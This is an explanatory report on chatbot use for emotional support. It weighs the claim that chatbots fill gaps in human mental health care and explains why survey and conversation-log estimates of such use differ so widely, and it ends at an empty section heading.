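# Who turns to chatbots for emotional support, at what hours, and what human care they lack

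## What emotional support from a chatbot is, and the claim that it fills a gap in care

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are systems that produce replies from patterns in enormous amounts of text. People use chatbots to draft emails, fix code and plan holidays, and some also write to them when they are sad, anxious, grieving or thinking about suicide.

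A common explanation for why people turn to chatbots for emotional support is that human care costs too much, is too far away or is unavailable at night, and the chatbot fills the gap. This is surely right for some people, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### What counts as emotional support

Studies differ on what counts as emotional support. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of users' trust in chatbots, describes emotional support among humans as care, empathy, reassurance and alternative perspectives that ease intense feelings and help people through personal difficulties. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Its instructions to a pair of chatbots separate emotional support (empathy, encouragement, validation, sympathy) from informational support (advice, referral, teaching). *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot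 users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, makes a similar distinction, coding reassurance separately from plans and recommendations.

It is more useful here to define emotional support broadly, as comfort, advice or a chance to talk when distressed. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) points out that users move among venting, reflection, companionship and practical problem-solving. Someone whose partner has just left may complain for ten minutes and then ask whether to text the ex, and it would be odd to count only the complaining as support. The drawback of a broad definition is that it includes many mild cases along with the serious ones.

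Psychotherapy is a professional form of emotional support that comes with obligations. Licensed providers follow a code of ethics, must report potential harm and answer to state licensing boards, as the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) explains. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, adds that therapists challenge distorted thoughts, which can be uncomfortable, and that their duty of care continues after the session ends. A chatbot can take a user through a standard therapy exercise without any of these obligations.

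Companionship is contact for its own sake and does not require distress. A man who chats with an AI character every evening because he enjoys it wants company, but in the week after his father's funeral he may want support from the same character. Seeking health information is also different from seeking support in principle, but the same question can do both. A student who asks "How long does a panic attack last?" for an essay wants a fact, while someone who asks it at a bus stop with a pounding heart also wants reassurance. This makes it difficult to count emotional conversations from chat logs.

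### Three kinds of chatbot, and two degrees of use

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, can help with almost any task, but their makers did not design them as mental health care. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a character to befriend or romance. Therapy apps, such as Wysa and Ash, are made specifically for emotional problems. Woebot was an early therapy app that relied on rules rather than a language model.

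Sources group these chatbots differently. The American Psychological Association puts Character.AI in the same group as ChatGPT, and *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, from the US youth mental health charity The Jed Foundation, also includes companion AI in the general-purpose group. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* separates assistants from companions and character platforms. That separation makes more sense for a question about motives, because someone who downloads a companion app is looking for a relationship, whereas a ChatGPT user may already have the app for homework.

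"Therapy app" is also a loose label. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* describes a spectrum from specialised chatbots, which companies can market as medical devices once the products are certified, to unregulated general-purpose ones. Many wellness apps fall in between. They address stress or low mood but avoid regulation as medical devices by making no medical claims. Evidence about one kind does not readily apply to another. The American Psychological Association notes that the studies suggesting benefits tested apps made for mental health, and that research on general-purpose chatbots does not yet support strong conclusions.

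Use means having turned to a chatbot for support at least once. Reliance means doing so often, or as the first or only source of support. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to get over an argument is a user, while a widower who writes to it every night and to nobody else relies on it. Neither word implies harm, though the American Psychological Association lists warning signs of over-reliance, including hiding the use and preferring the chatbot to human relationships. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that what looks like over-reliance may arise because other supports failed or were never there.

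### Where else a distressed person could turn

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) lists friends, family, therapy and religious communities as the traditional places for emotional support. Medicine provides a few more. The table gives the usual arrangements in the United States, though they vary a lot by place and insurance plan.

| Source | Who pays | Usual wait | Hours |
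|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | Nobody | None, if someone answers | Any hour, in principle; most are asleep at night |
| Family doctor | Insurer and patient; patient alone if uninsured | Days to weeks | Mostly weekday office hours, sometimes with an on-call line |
| Therapist | Insurer and patient if the therapist takes the plan; otherwise the patient | Often weeks or months for a first visit, then a regular slot | By appointment, mostly daytime and early evening |
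| Psychiatrist (a medical doctor who can prescribe) | As for a therapist | Around two months for a new patient | By appointment, mostly office hours |
| Crisis line, such as 988 | Free to the caller; governments fund much of it | Usually seconds or minutes | All hours |
| Emergency department | Insurer and patient, who may get a large bill | Often hours; longer for a psychiatric bed | All hours |

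Grohol cites a national study in which the median wait for an in-person appointment with a psychiatrist was 67 days. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial report, puts average waits for mental health services at more than three months.

Few services are open at night for people who need more than a friend but are not in an emergency. The two professional services that never close, the 988 Lifeline and hospital emergency departments, are meant for crises. 988 also takes calls from people who are upset but not in danger, though many of them may assume it is only for suicide. Emergency departments must examine anyone who arrives, whether or not they can pay, but few people would go to one because they felt lonely.

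In Britain the National Health Service pays for most of this care out of taxes. Cost then matters much less, but the queue remains.

### How Americans get health insurance

Most Americans under 65 get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. Others buy a plan themselves, often through the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created, where the government subsidises many buyers. Medicare, a federal programme, covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid covers people with low incomes. The states run it, partly with federal money, and some have declined to extend it to more low-income adults. In 2024 employer plans covered 53.8 percent of the population for at least part of the year, Medicare 19.1 percent, Medicaid 17.6 percent and directly purchased plans 10.7 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance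 Coverage in the United States*. Some people had more than one kind of coverage. Briones and Cohen (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, a report from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), put the uninsured at 8.8 percent, or 29.8 million people, between February and June 2026.

In 2025, 18.1 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had no health insurance in states that had not expanded Medicaid, compared with 9.0 percent in states that had, according to CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026). HealthExec's *11% of U.S. adults were uninsured in 2024, Census data shows* describes some working people who earn too much for a subsidy but too little to afford the premium. Many buyers now pay more because extra marketplace subsidies expired at the end of 2025, as Insurance Business' *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025* (2026) reports.

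People with insurance may still have to pay for care. Many plans have a deductible, the amount a patient must spend before the insurer starts to pay for most care, and a copayment, a fixed charge per visit. Plans also have networks of providers who have agreed terms with the insurer, and a patient who sees a therapist outside the network may have to pay the full fee. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026), an account of a Commonwealth Fund survey, uses the term "underinsured" for people whose plan does not give them affordable access to care.

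### The access-gap argument

An access gap is the difference between the human care a person needs at a given time and place and the care that person can get. Spelled out, the argument that chatbots fill it goes like this:

1. Many people in distress cannot get human care when they need it.
2. These people turn to chatbots more than others do.
3. They do so because of the gap.
4. Without the chatbot they would have had little or nothing.

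People who argue that chatbots fill a gap in care tend to focus on how scarce care is. Grohol describes the lack of clinicians, the waits, the distances and the costs, mentions stigma, and concludes that the appeal of a cheap system available at any time "is not difficult to understand". That is true, but we can't infer from a shortage of psychiatrists who is typing to ChatGPT, or why. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports a more careful version from proponents: a program that needs no human in real time *may* reach people without regular care and answer them without a wait. This is a claim about what chatbots could do, so it could be true even if most users have a therapist.

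Showing that people without care use chatbots more requires comparing them with people who have care. Even a clear difference would not establish the cause, because severe distress could make someone more likely both to have unmet needs and to try everything available, including chatbots. Interviews help somewhat. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* stopped going to therapy "because of cost and everything" and found the chatbot useful for picking through their own thoughts. This account fits the claim that chatbots fill a gap in care, but one case doesn't show how common the pattern is.

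The claim that chatbots fill a gap in care also depends on whether users cannot get human support or do not want it. Huang and colleagues write that people may turn to language models when they feel "unable or unwilling" to seek support from others, but only those who are unable have an access gap. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ash users, separates shame and fear of judgement from availability and cost. (Two of its four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.) This distinction is worth keeping because if shame counts as a lack of access, nearly every reason for preferring a chatbot becomes a gap in care, and no evidence could count against the claim. Someone who could see a therapist but would rather not still has a real problem, though more clinics would not solve it.

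The claim about what would have happened without the chatbot is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe it. It also matters most for judging whether the chatbot did any good. A chatbot conversation can replace human contact, add to it or lead to it, and a mediocre one compares much better with no conversation than with talking to a good friend.

### Awake at 2 a.m.

Ruth, an invented person, has insurance through her job and sees a therapist every Thursday. On a Tuesday at 2 a.m. she is awake after an argument with her brother. She writes to ChatGPT for twenty minutes and then falls asleep.

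Ruth hardly has an access gap over the week as a whole, but she arguably has one at that hour, because her therapist is asleep and she is not going to drive to an emergency department over a family quarrel. She could call 988, so whether she has a gap then depends partly on whether a crisis line is the kind of care she needs.

A survey about insurance and therapy would record Ruth as someone who has both and uses a chatbot anyway. If the sample included enough people like her, people with good care would seem to use chatbots as much as everyone else, and this would appear to refute the claim that chatbots fill a gap in care. But Ruth may have turned to the chatbot because her therapist was unavailable at 2 a.m. Almost all therapists are asleep then, so comparing people who have a therapist with people who don't would miss this gap.

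The hour might have had nothing to do with it. Even if her therapist had run a night line, Ruth might still have typed to ChatGPT because the phone was in her hand or because she was embarrassed by what she had said to her brother. In that case, the conversation would have happened without a gap in her ordinary care.

It also matters what she would have done without the chatbot. If she would have messaged a friend in another time zone, the chatbot took the friend's place, even if she opened it only because her therapist was unavailable. If she would have lain awake until the alarm, it didn't replace any human support. And if the quarrel was about something she would never tell another person, she would have kept it to herself at her Thursday appointment as well as at 2 a.m.

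## How many people use chatbots for emotional support, and why the estimates differ

No one has a reliable count of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Published estimates range from a few percent of people to well over half, so anyone can make the habit look rare or common by choosing which survey to cite.

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, by Bodner, Lim and colleagues, reviews surveys from January 2024 to April 2026 and puts the share of AI users who use it for this purpose at 3 to 70 percent. Neither figure is well supported. The paper cites Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the 3 percent, but Anthropic counted conversations, not users. The 70 percent is attributed to a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, yet the paper's own table lists only 12 percent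 of those teenagers as using AI for emotional or mental health support. Much of the spread between estimates comes from problems like these and has little to do with how people behave.

### The Pew surveys

The most useful American numbers come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew asked whether people ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49 percent said yes. A fifth of those users, or 10 percent of all adults, said they ever use one "for emotional support or advice". Pew asked separately about companionship, and 8 percent of users, or 4 percent of all adults, said they use chatbots for it. The margin of error for the full sample is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

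Younger adults are more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* breaks the same answers down by age: 20 percent of adults aged 18 to 29, 13 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 4 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 2 percent of those 65 and over. Part of the reason is that roughly three-quarters of the oldest group never use chatbots. But the 2 percent who use them for support are still fewer than one in ten of the chatbot users in that group, compared with about three in ten of the youngest users.

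*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly earlier Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Twelve percent had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice, and 16 percent for casual conversation. Since 64 percent had used a chatbot, about 19 percent of teenage users had sought support from one, almost the same share as among adult users.

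### Two much higher figures

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, got a number three times as large. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33 percent of 2,028 people in a census-representative UK survey had used AI models "for emotional purposes" in the last year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. (The report's summary rounds this up to "over a third".)

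A survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos produced a still higher estimate. They interviewed 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries between 12 January and 16 February 2026, and about 63 percent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for mental health-related questions (Iraola Iribarren, *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*, Euronews).

It would be surprising if Britons were three times as likely as Americans to confide in the same products. Countries may really differ, but there are plenty of more ordinary explanations to consider first.

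### What the question asks

Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. In the table that Bodner and colleagues compiled, 23 percent of the children sought advice from AI, 16 percent wanted a friend and 3 percent wanted emotional help or therapy. Someone quoting the survey could therefore report 3 percent or 23 percent, depending on what they counted as emotional support.

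The British figure of 33 percent covers companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support. Pew asked about emotional support and companionship separately. Combining the two would give at most 14 percent, assuming nobody said yes to both. Casual social chat might add more, but Pew did not ask adults about it.

AXA and Ipsos's wording, "mental health-related questions", is broad in a different way, but it can also miss people Pew would count. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the side effects of an antidepressant, or what to say to a depressed colleague, has asked such a question without necessarily wanting comfort. A man who spends an hour typing about his divorce may not think of it as mental health, so he could say no to AXA and yes to Pew.

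Pew's phrase "emotional support or advice" is also a bit ambiguous, because "advice" could mean emotional advice or advice of any kind. A respondent who once asked a chatbot how to handle a difficult boss might answer yes or no.

### The period, and how often

The longer the period a survey question covers, the more people should answer yes. The AI Security Institute asked about one year and Pew set no time limit, so the British figure should be lower than the American one if only timing differed. It is higher, which makes the gap between the two countries harder to explain.

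Pew asked adults whether they "ever use" chatbots for support, while teenagers reported whether they had ever used one that way. Because the adult question is in the present tense, it probably misses some people who tried it once and stopped.

Most of the people in the high estimates use chatbots for emotional support only occasionally. About a third of the British sample had used AI for emotional purposes. If the weekly and daily groups do not overlap, they add up to 12 percent of the sample, which leaves 21 percent who had done so less than once a week. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health. Of these students, 68.5 percent said they rarely did so, and none did so daily.

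Estimates also depend on when a survey was done, because chatbot use is spreading quickly. In August 2024, 33 percent of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot, compared with 49 percent in February 2026 (on a slightly different question). A national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 put use for mental health advice at 13.1 percent in early 2025, and a later study put it at 19.2 percent (KPRC Click2Houston, *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental*, 2026). An accurate estimate from 2024 may now be far too low.

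### A share of whom?

Pew's survey found that one in ten adults, or one in five chatbot users, use chatbots for emotional support. Either figure can mislead if the writer doesn't say which group it describes.

Even journal articles describe the same figure differently. Rousmaniere and colleagues surveyed 499 US adults with mental health conditions in February 2025 and reported a figure of 49 percent. Bernaerts and colleagues describe it as the share of participants who had used chatbots for psychological support, whereas Bodner and colleagues describe it as the share of *language model users* who had. If half the participants had never used a language model, the second version would mean that only about a quarter of all participants had used one for support. In either version, the figure covers only people with mental health conditions, who have more reason than most to look for help.

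Bodner and colleagues averaged the surveys they found and estimate that 27 percent of AI users use it for mental health support, or 30 percent without weighting. They acknowledge that the inputs are messy, but the average still deserves little trust and is much less useful than their table of individual surveys. It mixes shares of AI users with shares of whole populations. The largest sample in the table is a SurveyMonkey poll of 25,030 US adults, in which 23 percent of millennials and 8 percent of baby boomers used AI for emotional or mental health support. The reviewers used the 23 percent in their calculations as if it applied to everyone polled. Another input, for young people, came from parents in an 11-country survey, 36 percent of whom said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship.

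### Who ends up in the sample

Pew recruits its panel by writing to home addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's list. Nobody can join by clicking on an advert, and people who do not go online can answer by telephone. This is a probability sample, meaning that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, which makes the margin of error meaningful. Many cheaper surveys use volunteers from websites that pay people to fill in questionnaires. Those volunteers are online a lot, so they probably also use chatbots more than average. Pollsters can weight them to match the population on age, sex and region, but the 50-year-olds in the sample will still be keener internet users than is typical for their age.

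Random recruitment isn't perfect either. Pew's cumulative response rate is 3 percent, counting everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out. People who agree to answer Pew's surveys for years may differ from people who don't in ways that weighting cannot fix.

The AXA and Ipsos finding that 63 percent of people have asked a chatbot about mental health looks very doubtful as a guide to the United States. In Pew's survey, which began the week the AXA interviews ended, only 49 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for anything. Some of the other 17 countries may have far higher AI use, and the AXA sample excludes people over 75, but a gap this size suggests a sample full of AI enthusiasts, a question that could be read very broadly, or both. Interviewing 19,000 people makes the random error tiny but doesn't correct bias in who took part.

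The British survey is harder to judge. Its "census-representative" sample resembles the population on some census traits, but the institute didn't necessarily pick people at random. A separate survey of 2,000 British adults by the charity Mental Health UK, in October and November 2025, found that 37 percent used chatbots for their mental health. The two surveys worded their questions differently, and both gave figures of roughly a third. A chance result is therefore less likely, though both surveys could be biased in the same direction.

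Small convenience samples can give badly wrong estimates. In a study by Bernaerts and colleagues, about 40 percent of the 181 Belgian students had used chatbots for their mental health. These were applied psychology students earning course credit, and they had chosen to sign up for a study on this subject. For their second sample, the researchers advertised for members of the public who already used chatbots this way. That is a sensible way to learn why people do it, but it can't show how many people do.

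Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30 to 50 percent of the responses in online surveys that do not check who is answering. In their own comparison of polls, the average estimate was 19 percent among polls that verified respondents' identity and 35.8 percent among those that did not or did not report whether they had.

That comparison is suggestive, but there are only five verified polls. In one of them, a survey of 107 community members, 47 percent had used AI for therapy. The figures for the other four in the table are 5, 12, 15 and 16 percent. Without the 47 percent figure, the average drops from 19 percent to 12 percent.

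### Counting conversations instead of people

AI companies can look at what people type, which avoids the faulty memories and embarrassed answers of surveys, and their figures are much lower. In 2025 Anthropic searched about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 131,484 of them, or 2.9 percent, as affective, a category that included counselling, companionship, coaching and relationship advice. OpenAI's researchers looked at about 1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025 and found that 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection, according to Bernaerts and colleagues.

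These percentages can be consistent with a survey in which 30 percent of users say they have sought support. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each have 50 conversations a month, for a total of 50,000.

| Type of user | Number of users | Emotional conversations each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes about feelings | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Did so once | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Does so about once a week | 80 | 5 | 400 |
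| Writes about little else | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 1,400 |

Here 300 of the 1,000 users, or 30 percent, had at least one emotional conversation. But 1,400 out of 50,000 conversations is only 2.8 percent. The general rule is:

share of conversations = share of users × (emotional conversations per such user ÷ all conversations per user)

In this case that is 0.30 × (4.67 ÷ 50), or about 0.028. A typical supported user also has about 45 other conversations each month, on topics such as recipes, spreadsheets and homework, and these far outnumber the emotional ones.

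But the share of users who seek support can't be worked out from a conversation count alone. The same 1,400 conversations could come from 28 people who write only about their feelings, in which case only 2.8 percent of users would be seeking support. The length of the period also affects the two measures differently. Over a year, many more of the 1,000 users would have a bad night and seek support, raising the share of users above 30 percent, while the share of conversations might not change.

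In the example, 20 people (2 percent of the users) also produce more than half of the emotional conversations. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

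OpenAI has published a few figures as shares of both messages and users. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports that just over 5 percent of ChatGPT messages are about health, yet about a quarter of its 800 million weekly users send at least one such message in a week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental* reports estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.05 percent of messages, or about 1.2 million people and nine million messages, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of users was about five times the share of messages for health, and three times for suicidal intent. If a similar ratio held for the 1.9 percent of conversations that are about relationships and reflection, 6 to 10 percent of users would have one in a given week. This is a rough guess that mixes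 messages with conversations, but it makes the logs and the surveys look much less contradictory.

Estimates also depend on how conversations are classified as emotional, which at this scale is done by another language model. Phang and colleagues had a model check each conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or vulnerability. If it found one, it then checked narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking support. In the basic method, a single matching message was enough to flag the whole conversation, which the researchers acknowledge can produce false positives in long conversations. They also found that most of their emotional categories were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones, so a company that counts only typed chats will get a lower figure.

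Newer counts have not settled how many people use chatbots for emotional support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and found that roughly 6 percent sought personal guidance. That is about twice the earlier figure of 2.9 percent, but the two use different definitions. Guidance here meant asking what to do in one's own life, which would include someone asking whether to take a job in another city but probably not someone who only wanted to complain about an ex. Careers made up 26 percent of the guidance conversations, money 11 percent, and relationships 12 percent, or about 0.7 percent of the 639,000 conversations.

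OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages on personal accounts up to September 2026 and sorts them into asking, doing and expressing. The "expressing" category includes only messages that share views or feelings without seeking information or action, so it leaves out some emotional messages, such as "I can't stop crying, what should I do?", which counts as asking.

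### What the random samples support

Estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for emotional support range from about 10 to 16 percent. The lower figure is from Pew and the higher is from KFF, a health policy organisation whose poll began the day after Pew's ended and asked about mental health or emotional well-being. The difference is probably too large to be chance, and the most likely reason is the wording, since the polls were so close together. Among chatbot users, Pew's figure is about a fifth. Estimates for young people vary more, from 12 percent of those aged 13 to 17 to about 20 percent of adults under 30. All of these figures include very occasional use, so they are weak evidence of how many people rely on a chatbot.

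The British figure of one third is better read as a measure of any emotional or social use of AI over a year, so comparing it with Pew's 10 percent does not show that Britons confide in chatbots more than Americans do. The 63 percent from AXA and Ipsos is even less comparable with either figure. The 2.9 percent figure for Claude is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with percentages of people, and it and the later 6 percent should not be read as a trend.

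Surveys about health in general also can't be compared directly with surveys about emotional support, because they count other uses too. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of 3,488 US adults in a June 2026 Pew survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as understanding lab results. In the same survey, 22 percent said that chatbots do more to help than to hurt people who use them for stress, but this measures opinion, not use. A Gallup survey from late 2025 found that one in four US adults had used AI for "physical or mental health information", according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). That figure combines people who looked up a sore knee with people who were struggling emotionally.

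## Which people use chatbots for support, and which rely on them

If chatbots fill a gap in care, people who can't get human care should use them more than people who can. Few surveys measure access to care well enough to test this directly. Many more record age, sex, race, income and distress, which are somewhat related to how easily a person gets help, and a few record whether the respondent already sees a professional. Together, these surveys show fairly well who has tried a chatbot for support. It is much less clear who relies on one, and some of the traits linked to reliance seem to differ from those linked to trying one.

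### Two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21

The national figures of 13.1 and 19.2 percent for young Americans come from two surveys by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and several universities. In the first, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 2025) asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 if they had ever turned to generative AI for advice or help because they felt sad, angry or nervous. In the second, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026) put a similar question to 1,009 people in November 2025. Both surveys used panels of randomly recruited households.

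The second paper mistakenly dates the first survey to 2024. The first paper and Brown University School of Public Health (2025), whose researchers took part, both date it to February to March 2025. The increase from 13.1 to 19.2 percent, a rise of 47 percent, therefore took eight or nine months, although RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the surveys as a year apart. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, puts the rise at 60 percent, which comes from first rounding the two figures to one in eight and one in five.

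Some of the rise may come from changes in the wording. The second survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and many teenagers are stressed about exams but would not call themselves sad or nervous. Unlike the first, it also named Character.AI and Meta AI as examples of chatbots.

Most of the increase was among under-18s. Use among those aged 18 to 21 went from 22.2 to 24.1 percent, which could easily be chance because the first survey had only 147 people of that age. Combined with the overall figures, this implies that use among those aged 12 to 17 roughly doubled, from about 8 to about 16 percent.

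The share of all young people who sought advice from chatbots at least monthly was 8.6 percent in the first survey and 8.2 percent in the second. Among users, the share fell from 65.5 to 42.8 percent, because the additional users sought advice less than once a month. The second survey included only 184 users, so it could have missed a modest rise in frequent use, but the overall increase in users is not evidence that more young people have come to rely on chatbots. In November, 16.6 percent of users, or about 3 percent of all respondents, sought advice at least weekly.

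The second survey also asked users whether they had told anyone, and 63.3 percent had told no one. 28.0 percent had told a friend, and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. More than half of these users hardly ever seek advice from a chatbot, and someone who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves may not have thought it worth mentioning. Some of the others may be lonely teenagers who confide in a chatbot secretly.

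### Age and sex

A quarter of the girls and young women in the second RAND survey had used a chatbot for mental health advice, so their odds of having done so (the share who had divided by the share who had not) were 1 to 3. McBain and colleagues compared groups using adjusted odds ratios, which show how much the odds differ between two groups when the other measured traits are equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for females compared with males was 2.10, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.36 to 3.23. If the odds for females are 1 to 3, a ratio of 2.10 corresponds to about 14 percent of similar males, which makes females a bit less than twice as likely to have used a chatbot this way.

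Age mattered more. Compared with children aged 12 to 14, the adjusted odds ratio was 2.84 for those aged 15 to 17 and 3.65 for those aged 18 to 21. Among adults, use eventually declines with age. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025 for *From Chatbots to Confidants*. They found that 63 percent of respondents aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 and over.

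Access to care doesn't easily explain this age pattern. Most older people don't use chatbots for anything, as Pew's figures showed, and they don't have enough access to therapists to make chatbots unnecessary. Young adults are also more likely to be distressed, so the age pattern does little to show which of several explanations is right.

The sex difference in the RAND survey barely appears in two others. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found practically no difference between men and women in using chatbots for support (an adjusted odds ratio of 1.02). The rates were also nearly the same in the seven-country survey. Perhaps the difference exists mainly among the young. McBain and colleagues suggest that girls use chatbots more because more of them have mental health conditions.

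### Distress

Several studies find that distressed people use chatbots for support more than others do. One, published in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, is a November 2025 survey by psychologists at Tel-Hai, a university in northern Israel. It covered 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70 who had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar chatbot in the past year. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), 29.3 percent of them had at some point asked for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health, compared with 47 percent of those with severe psychological distress. Distress was the trait most closely linked to seeking support, ahead of age and sex. Anxiety was also linked to seeking support, but anxious people tend to score high on distress too, and the researchers could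 not separate the two.

The 47 percent figure measures use rather than reliance, because a single conversation was enough to count. It also excludes everyone who had not used AI in the past year, so it does not describe distressed people in general. Even among the AI users it covers, more than half of the severely distressed had never asked a chatbot for support.

A much larger Canadian study found a similar pattern. University of Ottawa researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12, and about 21 percent had used an AI chatbot for help with their feelings or for relationship advice. Of these pupils, 57.7 percent met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the rest, according to the university's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. That means roughly 35 percent of pupils with serious emotional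 problems had used AI this way, compared with about 14 percent of pupils without them.

Pupils who used AI for support were also lonelier and felt that they mattered less to other people. Serious emotional problems were almost twice as common among them as among other pupils, and 26 percent more common after the researchers adjusted for loneliness, mattering, demographic traits and use of AI for schoolwork. But if depression makes pupils lonelier, and they use chatbots because they are lonely, then adjusting for loneliness may remove part of the link between depression and chatbot use.

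Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes a study of 675 American students at two institutions. Moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety and suicidality were each associated with about twice the likelihood of using AI for mental health. Ueda and colleagues found a somewhat weaker link in their older sample, where respondents with moderate to severe symptoms on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health in a typical week.

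Distressed people unsurprisingly seek more support, and they presumably phone their friends more too. The finding matters here mostly because any survey that links chatbot use to unmet needs has to account for distress.

### People who already see a professional

Results from the two American surveys that covered contact with care seem to count against the claim that chatbots fill a gap in care. In the second RAND survey, 27.7 percent of young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17 percent of those who had not (adjusted odds ratio 1.89, interval 1.18 to 3.03).

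Ueda and colleagues found the same among adults. Those currently seeing a mental health professional had 2.14 times the odds of using AI for mental health in a typical week compared with those who had never seen one. Those who had seen one only in the past had 1.91 times the odds.

One possible explanation is that people who see professionals are more distressed. This is plausible for the RAND result, because that survey did not measure distress, so a recent talk with a doctor was probably partly a sign of it. It is less convincing for the adult survey, where the researchers adjusted for symptoms of depression and anxiety and for suicidal thoughts and still found the association. However, four questions about recent symptoms are a crude measure. Someone with a long history of depression who is doing fairly well in therapy would score as healthy and still have a lot to talk about. People who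 have been to therapy may also be more willing than others to put their feelings into words, whether to a person or a program.

People who have seen a professional may also still lack enough care. A girl who mentioned her panic attacks to a paediatrician in June and has been on a waiting list ever since would count as being in contact with care. So would Ruth, who has a therapist but is awake at 2 a.m. People who have never seen a professional include many who never needed one, and who probably use chatbots for support less often than other people. Neither survey makes the useful comparison, which is between people who needed care and got it and people who needed it but didn't get it.

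Most chatbot users in these surveys were outside professional care, but so were most respondents overall. About 70 percent of the young users in the RAND survey had not spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, compared with 79 percent of all respondents. In the adult survey, 73 percent of weekly users were not currently seeing a professional, compared with 78 percent of the whole sample. On their own, the user figures could give the mistaken impression that chatbots especially reach people outside the health system.

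These surveys are consistent with the idea that people turn to chatbots for whatever their doctor or therapist does not provide. They rule out the simpler claim that people with a doctor or therapist have little use for a chatbot.

### Status, income and place

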